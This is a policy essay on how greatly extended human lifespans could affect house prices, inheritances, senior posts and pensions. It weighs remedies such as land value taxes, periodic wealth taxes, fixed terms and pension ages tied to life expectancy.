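The economist William Fischel argued in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that homeowners vote to restrict building because their home is their largest asset and they can't insure its value. If longer lives raise house prices, owners have more to protect and more reason to vote for stricter rules, which raise prices again. Political beliefs seem to do little to prevent this. In survey experiments reported in *Where Self-Interest Trumps Ideology*, liberal American homeowners were barely more likely than conservative ones to support dense housing. Appeals to owners' self-interest reduced support further, and messages about the benefits to poorer families barely offset that drop.

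This loop has a limit. In the average large American city, a 10 per cent rise in demand raises prices by about 4 per cent, and would raise them by 14 per cent if owners blocked all building. Voters can also reverse the loop. More than 100 American cities have loosened their rules to allow more homes, according to Connolly (2025), in *Putting the “Why” in YIMBY*, often with support from the "Yes In My Backyard" (YIMBY) movement. High prices lead some people to oppose restrictions and others to support them, though the opponents are younger and vote less.

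Expectations could push land prices much further. If people buy land because they expect its price to rise, their purchases raise the price, which seems to confirm the expectation. Hopes of higher incomes can start this process, as in the housing model of Hirano and Toda, and the boom ends if the incomes don't arrive.

Farmland in Iowa may show the same process over a longer period. Between 1994 and 2025, rents fell by 37 per cent and the price of land doubled, both relative to American GDP. The yearly rent therefore dropped from 7.5 to 2.3 per cent of the price. Hirano and Toda (2026) estimate in *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* that half of the average price in 2025 was a bubble, meaning that future rents do not justify that half.

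Falling interest rates could also explain a high price relative to rent, but they should raise prices most in districts where land was already expensive relative to its rent. A bubble that added the same amount per dollar of rent everywhere should instead narrow the relative differences in price-to-rent ratios between districts, and those differences did narrow. The estimate of a half assumes that nothing else changed these differences, so it is much less certain than the fall in the yield.

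A crash would hurt recent buyers without taking back what sellers gained in the boom. Suppose a young couple borrow 400,000 to buy a home for 500,000, and its price then falls by half. They owe 150,000 more than the home is worth, while the older owner who sold it to them keeps the 500,000. People who had waited to buy would gain from the crash if they still had jobs and could get a mortgage.

If people inherit later, money from living parents could decide who can buy a first home. A household that saves 8,000 a year needs ten years to save a 20 per cent deposit on a home that costs 400,000. If prices rise by 10 per cent, the deposit rises by 8,000 and the household has to save for another year. Parents who own a similar home gain 40,000. If they pass some of it on, their children can bid more, which pushes prices further beyond what people whose parents rent can afford.

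Earlier gifts therefore narrow the gap between old and young in families that own property, but widen it between young people with rich parents and those without. The process probably has a limit here too, because parents who expect to live to 112 need to keep most of what they have.

The effect on workers' taxes could be much larger. Suppose people work from 25 to 65 and the state pays pensions of half the average wage out of workers' contributions. If everyone dies at 82 and the number of births is constant, people draw pensions for 17 years after 40 years of work, and contributions take 21 per cent of wages. That share would be 34 per cent if people lived to 92 and 59 per cent if they lived to 112. With a lifespan of 112 and 1.5 children per woman, it would eventually reach 96 per cent, which no government could collect.

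In the imaginary country with 100,000 births a year, in the fast case, the number of pensioners rises from 1.7 million to 4.7 million in forty years, because 100,000 people turn 65 each year while only 25,000 die. Higher pension contributions would leave young workers with less money for a home or children. If they had fewer children as a result, there would be fewer workers to pay the next generation's pensions.

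Private pension funds could also make their own position worse. Those that needed more money would buy more bonds, which lowers interest rates. If the rate fell from 2 to 1 per cent, the cost of a pension until age 112 would rise from 606,000 to 747,000, and the funds would need still more bonds.

Hirano and Toda proved that in their model, a government can borrow to pay pensions and keep replacing old loans with new ones forever, without raising taxes, only if land prices contain a bubble. Government debt then replaces part of the bubble in people's savings. This can't work if land keeps earning at least some minimum share of national income. A government that relied on permanent borrowing would therefore depend on the same expectations that keep land expensive. If buyers lost confidence, the young could face a housing crash and a tax rise at the same time.

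### The three cases compared

The table's pension figures use an interest rate of 2 per cent. The pension ages are those at which a yearly pension of 20,000 would require no more money set aside at 65 than it does today.

| | Slow case | Fast case | No-ageing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | Stable in most places. Deaths free 20% fewer homes, and builders can usually make up the difference. | Stable only where building is easy. Deaths free 75% fewer homes for forty years. | Stable only where building is easy. Hardly any homes become free, but with 1.5 children per woman the population never doubles. |
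| Estates | Mostly stable. Children inherit at 62, and larger estates and gifts offset part of the delay. | Unstable. Yearly inheritances fall from 12.6% to 2–3% of national income, and family gifts favour the children of the rich. | Unstable. Inheritances fall to 0.6% of national income, and fortunes rarely divide. |
| Posts | Mostly stable. Openings fall by at most a fifth, and new organisations add some. | Stable in growing fields, unstable on courts and in other bodies of fixed size. | Unstable without fixed terms. Twenty department heads produce one opening in about fifty years. |
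| Pensions | Stable if the pension age rises to about 72. | Unstable unless the pension age rises to about 84. | Unstable at any ordinary pension age. The age would have to be about 123. |

The pension ages are lower than one might expect because money set aside at 65 earns interest until the first payment. A pension paid from age 84 to 112 lasts 28 years, compared with 17 today. People who work longer also pay in for longer, so slightly lower ages might be enough.

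In the no-ageing case, a country with few children would need at most about twice as many homes as it has today, and the housing shortage would end once builders had finished them. Supreme court seats would remain scarce because their number would stay the same.

The speed at which lifespans rise matters most for promises people have already made. If lifespans rose by 30 years over 120 years instead of over 40, workers could adjust their savings and governments could adjust pension ages before most of the cost arrived. Inheritances would eventually be delayed just as long, but each cohort would wait only a little longer than the one before.

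### Changing one condition at a time

Good health in old age makes pensions easier to pay for but homes and posts harder for the young to get. If people were frail during the thirty extra years in the fast case, they would still give up their homes and posts at about the usual ages. But their pensions would cost just as much, and somebody would also have to pay for decades of care. Scott and Piot (2025), in *The Longevity Dividend*, note that healthy life expectancy has grown more slowly than life expectancy. They also report that a 20 per cent reduction in six major chronic diseases would raise British GDP by 1.5 per cent within ten years, mainly because more people between 50 and 64 would work.

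Healthy people can work longer, and this has the largest effect on pensions. In the example's fast case, where contributions are 59 per cent of wages, retirement at 80 would lower them to 29 per cent, and retirement at 86 would bring them back to 21 per cent. Raising the pension age alone may not keep people in work that long. Nearly 90 per cent of Europeans in their late forties are in the labour force, but fewer than half of those in their early sixties are, and Scott and Piot argue that a higher pension age does little to help people keep working. In Britain, people diagnosed with heart disease at 50 are 11 times more likely to leave work.

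Later retirement also blocks promotions if people stay in the same posts. If the widow hands over her department at 67 and works as an ordinary doctor until 80, she pays pension contributions for thirteen more years and the younger doctor gets the post on time. The best outcome for both pensions and promotions is therefore for older people to keep working but give up authority, which many of them would dislike.

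Extra demand for homes raises prices less where building is easier. If 37 per cent more people wanted homes, the supply elasticities for different places imply that prices would rise by about 5 per cent in Wichita, 14 per cent in the average large American city and 42 per cent in the Netherlands. These figures are rough, and the assumed increase in demand is much larger than any in the data. Building more would not help with courts or pensions, but it would weaken the other housing feedback loops, because buyers would have less reason to expect rising prices and young people would need less help from their parents.

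Giving the treatment only to the rich would cause less of a housing shortage and a smaller pension bill than giving it to everyone, but it would concentrate wealth and authority in fewer hands. If only the richest tenth of people got it in the fast case, total deaths would fall by about 7.5 per cent instead of 75 per cent. Most homes would change hands as they do now, and state pensions would cost only slightly more. But the richest tenth hold many of the senior posts and leave a large part of all wealth. If their estates made up 56 per cent of the total, as the largest tenth of inheritances did in Sweden, the yearly flow of inheritances would fall by about 42 per cent. Narrow access would also mean that poorer people died decades earlier than they had to.

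It also matters whether wages or lifespans rise first. Suppose AI raises wages by 4 per cent a year for twenty years before lifespans begin to rise, while pensions only keep up with prices. Wages would be 2.2 times as high, and the contribution in the fast case would be 27 per cent instead of 59. Pensioners would be as well off as today, though much poorer than workers. Higher interest rates during the boom would also make private pensions cheaper to fund.

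If people started living longer before AI raised incomes, governments would owe the extra pensions before they had the income to pay for them. The income gains seem more likely to come first, because firms are already investing in AI. But that order helps the young only if the gains reach them as wages or as benefits funded by taxes on AI's owners.

### Early signs

A transition is most likely to fail if it happens fast, treatments keep old people healthy but reach the rich first, and the country builds few homes and keeps its pension age at 65. It would be worse if AI's gains went mainly to people who already own assets. Each problem would make the others harder to solve. High housing costs and pension contributions would leave the young unable to save, older voters would defend their pensions and oppose new building near their homes, and a government that borrowed to avoid the conflict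 would depend on land staying expensive.

A transition is most likely to be stable if lifespans rise gradually, everybody gets the treatment, and people stay well enough to work. The country would also need to build housing freely, move people out of senior posts while keeping them employed, and see young people's wages rise before pension spending does. Even the fast case could be manageable for housing and pensions if the other conditions were met, though people would still inherit at 82.

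| | Sign that a transition may fail | Sign that it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Death rates fall much faster among the rich | Death rates and illness fall together at every income |
| Homes | Prices rise faster than both rents and young people's wages | Builders finish more homes where prices rise most |
| Estates | More first-time buyers depend on money from their parents | Young people without family money buy at the same ages as before |
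| Posts | The average age of new heads and judges rises | More people over 65 work, but fewer hold the top posts |
| Pensions | Governments borrow to pay pensions while the pension age stays fixed | Pension ages and contributions change before funds run short |

The signs today are mixed, and most of them have causes other than longer lives. The typical American first-time buyer is 40, and completions of new homes have slowed. But many American cities have loosened their building rules, and according to Scott and Piot, people over 50 account for 90 per cent of the growth in European employment over the past decade.

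The price of taking on other people's longevity risk might change before any of these, because insurers lose money if they notice a change too late. Companies that bought AIDS patients' life insurance policies had to give up that business within a few years of the first effective drugs. The consultancy LCP links renewed interest in British longevity swaps, which have reached record volume, to record-low death rates after the pandemic. Those death rates are a return to ordinary progress, so the swaps are not yet a warning that a drug is slowing ageing.

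## Which policies would keep homes, wealth and posts within reach of the young?

Old people own more than young people almost everywhere, and the young mostly accept this because they expect to be old and better off one day. Much longer lives would make that expectation less reliable. How much governments should do depends on what is unfair about the old holding most of the property and senior posts.

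### Whole lives, or people living side by side

In her doctoral thesis, the political philosopher Juliana Bidadanure imagines a state that lets everyone over 65 travel free on public transport. A 20-year-old pays now but will travel free in 45 years, so over a whole life nobody gets less than anyone else. But if today's students pay for degrees that the previous cohort got free, they do get less over their whole lives, because they will never belong to that cohort.

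The philosopher Norman Daniels, in *Justice between Age Groups*, proposed a test for rules that treat ages differently. Under this test, a fair share for people of each age is whatever a prudent person would set aside for that age when spreading a fixed amount of income and health care over a whole life. Such a person might accept a small rented flat at 25 in return for a house and a good pension at 70.

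Dennis McKerlie objected that comparing whole lives permits too much inequality between old and young. A society could leave its old people in misery next to comfortable young people who will be just as miserable when they are old. Everyone's life would be equally good overall, yet the arrangement seems wrong. McKerlie concluded that inequality between people living at the same time matters in itself.

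Bidadanure (2023), in *Justice Across Ages*, takes a narrower position. She has no objection to two flatmates taking turns at the cleaning, but she would object if they took yearly turns at ordering each other about. On her reasoning, it is unjust if the old own the homes of the young, control their promotions and outvote them on new building, even if the young will one day do the same to others.

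The cohorts caught in the transition are the hardest case for anyone who compares whole lives, because taking turns is fair only if the turns are similar. The table shows the fast case, assuming that people have children at thirty and that everyone died at 82 until 2026.

| Year of birth | Inherits at | Dies at | Years of owning the inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 52 | 82 | 30 |
| 1954 to 1974 | 52 | 112 | 60 |
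| 1984 or later | 82 | 112 | 30 |

Somebody born in 1984 inherits thirty years later than somebody born in 1974 and owns the property for half as long, purely because of their date of birth. But compared with somebody born in 1944, they own it for just as long and live thirty years longer. The prudent saver can't say which comparison is right, because they plan a life under fixed rules. Daniels recognised a similar problem in pension systems, where young contributors ask "will it be there for me when I am old?"

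The comparison with people born in 1974 seems better. The same medicine gives them a windfall and makes those behind them wait longer, so a government could reasonably move some of the gain to those kept waiting.

Taking turns also fails people who die young. Sá Valente (2023) discusses a "late paradise" in *Longevity and Age-Group Justice*, a society where life is hard for the young and wonderful for the old. People who die early get only the hard part. People aged 15 to 65 accounted for one in five deaths in Europe between 2015 and 2020. Nobody can tell which 25-year-olds will die early, so the only way to help them is to help all 25-year-olds. This is a strong reason to prefer policies that reach people early in adult life.

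### Why not hold back the treatment?

A government could keep homes and posts changing hands by banning life extension. The philosopher John Davis argues against this in *New Methuselahs* (2018). He accepts that the state may limit one person's freedom to prevent harm to others, but he doesn't think unequal access is harmful enough to justify a ban. In the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer* (2018), he points out that there are too few organs for everyone who needs a transplant, yet nobody wants to ban transplants. A ban would make some people worse off without making anyone better off, and might delay the day when the treatment became cheap enough for everybody.

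A ban on life-extending treatment would benefit someone if it freed a house or a post. But Davis argued in *Collective suttee* (2004) that the burdens on people who go without the treatment are probably too small to justify denying others decades or centuries of life.

His argument is even stronger if everyone can have the treatment. A ban would let the widow's daughter inherit the house at 54 instead of 84, but she and her mother would each lose thirty years of life. Hardly anyone would choose that for a house, especially when a government could build more houses. The argument is weaker for harms that are hard to repair any other way, such as a dictator staying in power for another thirty years.

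In ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, Davis does support one restriction, "Forced Choice", which makes people choose between a longer life and having as many children as they like. He calculates that a billion people who live to 150 and have 1.5 children per woman would become three billion in 125 years and stay at that number. The threefold rise is roughly right if the billion all start out young and childless, but a real population would grow much less because it includes many people who have already had their children. The total also could not stay at three billion, because each generation would be smaller than the one before. Low fertility already achieves most of what Forced Choice is meant to achieve, and a limit on births would make the electorate older still.

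### A tax on the value of land

A land value tax takes a share of a site's rent each year and leaves the building untaxed. If a site's rent is 10,000 a year and the interest rate is three percentage points above rent growth, its price is about 10,000/0.03, or 333,000. If the government takes half the rent, the owner keeps 5,000 a year and the price falls to about 167,000.

| | No tax | Half the rent taxed |
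|---|---|---|
| Price of the site | 333,000 | 167,000 |
| A 20 per cent deposit | 67,000 | 33,000 |
| Tax in the first year | none | 5,000 |
| Owner's gain if the interest rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent | 167,000 | 83,000 |

Whoever owns the site when the government announces the tax loses 167,000. Later buyers neither gain nor lose overall, because they pay 167,000 less for the land but owe a tax worth the same amount. But they need only half the deposit, which matters a lot to someone with a good wage and no help from their parents. If longer lives later push interest rates down, the tax also halves any windfall to owners.

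Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain why economists favour land taxes. A tax on wages can discourage work and a tax on machines can discourage investment, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. If AI moves income from workers to owners, governments will lose tax revenue from wages, and land will become more important to tax. Korinek and Lockwood accept that governments use land taxes much less than the theory recommends, because it is hard to separate the value of a site from the value of improvements to it, and because the taxes are politically hard to pass.

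Evidence from Denmark, which taxes land separately from buildings, supports the arithmetic. A 2007 reform merged many municipalities and changed their land tax rates. Anne Kristine Høj, Mads Rahbek Jørgensen and Poul Schou found in *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (2018) that house prices changed by the full value of the expected change in tax. People who owned homes at the time therefore bore all of the loss where the tax rose and received all of the gain where it fell.

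Pittsburgh raised its tax rate on land to more than five times its rate on buildings in 1979 and 1980. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found in *The Impact of Urban Land Taxation* (1997) that construction then grew strongly there while it fell in most comparable cities. They attributed the growth mainly to a shortage of offices, but thought the land tax helped by letting the city avoid other taxes that would have discouraged building. Pittsburgh gave up the system in 2001, after a revaluation sharply increased many owners' bills.

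The most common objection to a land tax is that an old person may own a valuable site but have little income. Denmark lets pensioners borrow the tax against their home and repay it when they sell or die. That works well for someone who lives another ten or fifteen years. But if the debt grows at 5 per cent interest and the tax rises with rents, the debt equals the price of the site after 24 years. In the fast case, someone who began borrowing at 70 would reach that point at 94, with 18 years still to live. Governments would have to limit how long people could postpone payment, or let the debt exceed the price of the site and recover the rest from the value of the building.

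A land tax also can't raise more than the total rent because, as Trammell and Patel point out, nobody would want to own a site taxed at more than its rent. They think land and other natural resources earn too little of the world's income for such taxes to contain inequality on their own.

The revenue could still help the young a great deal. If land rents are 5 per cent of national income, a 50 per cent tax on them would raise 2.5 per cent of national income. In a steady population that lives to 82, one person in 82 turns 25 each year, so the government could give every 25-year-old about two years' average income (2.5 per cent × 82). That would pay the deposit on a home in many cities, and would also reach people who will die young.

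### Taxes that don't wait for a death

Trusts and foundations don't die, so some governments already tax them at fixed intervals. Germany taxes family foundations every thirty years as if their property had passed to two children, and lets them pay in thirty yearly instalments with interest. Britain charges many trusts up to 6 per cent of their value every ten years. Every 21 years, Canada taxes most trusts on their gains as if they had sold everything they own.

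A government could apply any of these rules to people. Estate taxes bring in far less when deaths are rare, but a tax charged every thirty years would bring in as much as before. Taxing gains at fixed intervals would also remove the American incentive to keep a house or a company until death, because the owner would owe the tax whether or not she sold. The rates would matter a lot, since three British charges of 6 per cent take about 17 per cent of a fortune over thirty years, while a typical estate tax of 40 per cent takes more than twice as much at once.

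Owners of family firms and valuable homes would object most, because they might have to sell or borrow to pay. Paying in instalments solves much of that problem. Valuation is harder, since nobody knows what a private company is worth until it is sold, and owners have an incentive to understate its value.

Rich people can also move or hide their wealth. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (2022), by Marius Brülhart, Jonathan Gruber, Matthias Krapf and Kurt Schmidheiny, measures the response in Switzerland, where cantons set their own wealth taxes. When a canton cut its tax rate by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43 per cent within six years. About a quarter of this increase came from people moving to the canton, and about a fifth from higher house prices. Moving between cantons is easier than leaving a country, though people can move their investments abroad more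 easily than they can emigrate.

AI could make this problem worse. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the investor will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after a little over eight years. If robots raised the return to 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want a worldwide tax, but admit that governments would struggle to agree on one.

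Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing wealth while people are still the main consumers. They prefer a tax on consumption, which doesn't discourage saving and falls on existing fortunes when their owners spend them. A 25 per cent rate cuts what people can buy by a fifth. Retired people living on savings would pay it for 47 years in the fast case, so it would spread the cost of government more evenly between ages than a tax on wages.

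A tax on spending would miss fortunes that nobody spends, which are the most likely to grow without limit if their owners live to 112. Korinek and Lockwood recognise this problem in a more distant future, when AI companies produce nearly everything and their few owners already have all they want. In their model, the best policy is then to tax AI capital itself. In the simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent a year. Trammell and Patel would tax capital sooner, because they want to spread ownership and the power that comes with it, not only income. Their argument is the better one for young people, because someone who receives a yearly payment from the government still depends on others for a home and a job.

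### A tax on what each person receives

Ireland taxes the person who receives an inheritance or gift, not the estate. Each person can receive €400,000 tax-free from their parents over a lifetime and pays 33 per cent on anything above that. Gifts and inheritances received since December 1991 count towards the limit. An only child who inherits €2 million from a parent owes €528,000, whereas five children who share the same sum equally owe nothing. The OECD recommended taxes of this kind in *Inheritance Taxation in OECD Countries* (2021).

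The Irish tax gives families a reason to pass wealth on early. If a parent gives a 35-year-old child €400,000, the child owes nothing, and later growth is tax-free until the child sells. If the parent keeps the money until the child is 82 and it grows by 4 per cent a year, the child receives about €2.5 million and owes about €700,000. Even if the allowance rose by 2 per cent a year, the child would owe about €500,000.

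People with rich parents and no siblings would lose under an Irish-style tax, as would anyone whose parents live long and can't afford to give early. Alstott and colleagues report that the legal scholar John Morley expects people who may reach 100 to have less left at death and to prefer giving during life. They warn that lifetime giving could entrench inequality, because most parents can't afford to give much. The tax would therefore bring money to some young people sooner and leave others further behind.

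Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and use the money to add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment for every baby. They note that about half of what people leave is money they had saved for later years they didn't live to see. Taxing inheritances should therefore do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital.

An inheritance tax is a poor way to pay for such grants during a fast transition, and a land tax would be much more reliable. At today's death rates, French taxes on inheritances and gifts could fund a grant of a little over half a year's average income for each 25-year-old. In the fast case, the grant would fall to about two months' income.

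Korinek and Lockwood suggest another source, a public fund that buys shares in AI companies early and pays out the returns. Nobody loses when the fund buys shares at the market price, though taxpayers share the loss if AI companies do badly.

### More homes, and homes with an end date

Taxes can change who owns existing homes, but only building adds more. Auckland's reform shows that looser rules can increase construction, though neighbours often resist them. In 1998 Houston cut the minimum plot in its inner area from 5,000 square feet to as little as 1,400, which let builders replace one house with three. It reduced resistance by letting residents of a street petition to keep larger plots. Some did, but builders still put up tens of thousands of narrow townhouses elsewhere.

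Owners who dislike the extra traffic and noise lose from such reforms, while those who sell to a builder gain. Exemptions make a reform easier to pass but weaken it where it matters most, because residents of the best locations are the most likely to ask for them. A land tax would counter this by making it expensive to refuse new homes, since owners would owe the same tax for their location whether each plot housed one family or three.

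Governments could also let people own homes only for a limited time. Most Singaporeans live in flats that the government sells on 99-year leases. When a lease ends, the land and the flat return to the state, which can build again and sell to a new generation. The first housing estate to reach that point was a group of 191 small houses in the Geylang district, whose sixty-year leases expired at the end of 2020. The owners got no compensation.

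A new long lease costs almost as much as permanent ownership because buyers care little about what happens a century from now. The table uses the same site and the same three-point gap as before.

| Years left on the lease | Price | Share of the price of permanent ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 314,000 | 94% |
| 60 | 275,000 | 82% |
| 30 | 194,000 | 58% |

Leases therefore do little to make new homes cheaper, but they guarantee that a site will change hands even if its owner doesn't die. The young can also buy an old lease at a discount. People who own a lease near its end lose out, and they may be poor, old or both.

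Longer lives would make this worse. Someone who buys a flat at 35 with sixty years left on the lease will be 95 when it expires. Few people live that long now, but in the fast case the owner would lose their home with 17 years left to live. Singapore already restricts how much of their retirement savings people can put into a flat whose lease won't last until the youngest buyer is 95. It would have to raise that age, and many older flats would become harder to sell.

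China shows how hard it is to enforce the end date of a land lease. The state owns urban land there and sells the right to use it for up to seventy years for housing. In 2016, some shorter leases in the city of Wenzhou ran out, and officials asked owners to pay about a third of their home's value to renew. After a public outcry, the central government let them renew without paying. Under China's civil code, in force since 2021, residential land rights renew automatically, and any fee is left to later laws. China's government gave way over a few flats even though it faces no competitive elections, so an elected government would probably give way to millions of 95-year-old leaseholders.

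Governments could make leases more credible by charging a yearly rent from the start, so that owners never pay for the full value of the land. Canberra did this for decades, charging leaseholders 5 per cent of the land's value each year. The Australian government abolished the charge in 1970, giving existing leaseholders a large windfall.

### Fixed terms instead of age limits

If a hospital with 20 department heads gave each a ten-year term, two posts would open every year, however long people lived, compared with 1.2 a year today. More people would get to lead a department, though for less time. Unlike an age limit, a fixed term wouldn't need to change as people lived longer, and it wouldn't exclude a capable 80-year-old who had never held the post.

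Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single term of twelve years or until they turn 68, whichever comes first. A common proposal for the US Supreme Court is an 18-year term, with one of the nine seats opening every two years. Each president would then appoint two justices per four-year term, whereas the number now depends on when justices die or retire. A two-term president would appoint four of the nine, which many lawyers think would tie the court too closely to elections. Judges might also try to please future employers, though a good pension and limits on later jobs would reduce that risk.

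Reformers often exempt sitting judges to avoid a legal fight. With longer lives, that exemption would delay the benefits for a very long time. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, born in 1972, could stay on the court until 2084 in the fast case.

Companies rarely limit how long their chief executives serve, but since 2021 India's central bank has capped the tenure of private banks' chief executives at 15 years. Uday Kotak, who had run Kotak Mahindra Bank since founding it, stepped down in 2023. He stayed on the board and kept about a quarter of the shares, so the rule opened the post without removing his influence. Fixed terms work better when authority comes with the job, as in the widow's post, than when it comes from ownership, as it can for a founder.

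Term limits can also shift power to unelected people. John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed American state legislators for *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006) and found that term limits had shifted influence from legislators to governors, but had hardly changed what kinds of people won seats. Short limits seem to cause most of the trouble, because members leave just as they have learned the work. Terms of twelve to eighteen years would avoid much of this and still be far shorter than a sixty-year career.

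### Retirement ages that follow life expectancy

Denmark has linked its state pension age to life expectancy since a broad cross-party agreement in 2006. Parliament reviews the age every five years, can raise it by at most one year each time, and gives fifteen years' notice. The long-run aim is for people to draw a pension for about 14.5 years. The age is now 67 and will rise to 68 in 2030, 69 in 2035 and 70 in 2040.

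Denmark's pension age can rise by at most one year every five years, or two years per decade, which matches the rise in lifespans in the slow case. In the fast case, even if parliament raised the age by the maximum every time, it would reach only 75 by 2065, while people would live to about 111 and so draw pensions for 36 years. A rule for a fast transition would need larger steps and shorter notice, but the long notice is probably one reason why Danish voters have accepted the system.

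People in poor health lose the largest share of their pension when the pension age rises. A one-year rise takes 10% from someone who would have drawn a pension for ten years, but only 4% from someone who would have drawn it for 25. Alstott and colleagues report the view of Nina Kohn, a legal scholar, that policies based on age tend to hurt people who are already disadvantaged and that help should go to those who need it instead. Denmark has gone some way towards this by letting people with very long working lives retire up to three years early.

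Even rules that automatically link the retirement age to life expectancy depend on politicians to keep them. Slovakia ended its link in 2019 and put a maximum retirement age of 64 in its constitution, then restored the link in 2022. In Denmark, Mette Frederiksen said as prime minister in 2024 that the retirement age could not keep rising automatically after it reached 70.

A later pension age would work best alongside fixed terms, so that people who work longer don't also keep senior posts longer.

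### Giving everyone the treatment

Davis thinks justice requires society to subsidise life extension as far as it can afford to. Egypt's campaign against hepatitis C shows that even a poor country can do this for some drugs. The first highly effective cure, sofosbuvir, went on sale in the United States in 2013 at $84,000 for a twelve-week course. Egypt negotiated a price of about $900, and local manufacturers later made the drug for far less. Imam Waked and colleagues reported in *Screening and Treatment Program to Eliminate Hepatitis C in Egypt* (2020) that the country tested nearly 50 million people in seven months and offered those infected free treatment, which by then cost about $45 per person.

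When governments bargain this hard, drug companies and their shareholders lose some profit and might put less money into the next drug. Rich countries can reduce that risk by paying more than poor ones. If the treatment turns out to be a complex gene therapy that local manufacturers can't easily copy, taxpayers would face a much larger bill.

Wide access to life-extending treatments would increase demand for homes and pensions, but that is a reason to build homes and raise pension ages, not to let poorer people die decades earlier. Wide access would also prevent most of the damage that Blake fears from very unequal lifespans.

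A government could ask for something in return for the treatment, as Davis does with Forced Choice. It might offer the treatment free to anyone who agreed to start their pension later. Someone who refused would keep the old pension age and expect a shorter life, so the state would break no promise. But a builder with a bad back would face a much harder choice than a lawyer, and would need a way to claim a disability pension.

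### What would older voters accept?

Free treatment would be the easiest of these policies to pass, since old voters would benefit first. Fixed terms are popular too. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 87 per cent of Americans supported term limits for Congress. The obstacle is that politicians would have to vote to limit their own time in office.

Voters are more willing to accept a later pension age if it doesn't affect people who are about to retire. Fifteen years' notice leaves today's 60-year-olds unaffected. But delaying the change would work less well for taxes in a long-lived society. The median voter in the fast case is 69 and has 43 years left to live, so a tax that starts in twenty years would still affect her.

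Phasing in a land tax also protects owners only partly, because buyers lower their offers to reflect future tax. If the tax on the 333,000 site rose steadily to half the rent over forty years, the price would fall by about 100,000, or 30 per cent, on the day of the announcement, compared with 50 per cent if the full tax applied immediately.

Canberra's government has nevertheless managed a gradual change. In 2012 it began a twenty-year plan to replace the tax on buying a home with higher yearly charges based on land value. The opposition warned that these charges would triple, but the governing party has stayed in office through every election since. Voters could see a benefit, because the old tax had made moving more expensive, including for older people who wanted a smaller home.

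Full compensation would remove the owners' loss. The government could borrow 167,000 and pay it to the owner of the site, but the repayments would use up all the value of the future tax. The public would gain only if land later became more valuable than expected. If the interest rate fell from 5 to 4 per cent, for instance, the future tax would be worth 250,000 instead of 167,000, and the extra 83,000 would go to the public. Full compensation would therefore be most worthwhile before longer lives had raised land prices.

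Governments often wait too long to respond to economic change. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) lists the major changes in public finance since the late nineteenth century, from the welfare state to value added tax. Each responded to a major shift in the economy, and some came late. A late land tax would hit recent buyers instead of the sellers who profited. Suppose the widow sells her site to the younger doctor for 500,000 after interest rates have fallen, and the government then taxes half the rent. The price drops to 250,000. The widow keeps her gain, while the doctor, who borrowed most of the money, owes more than the land is worth.
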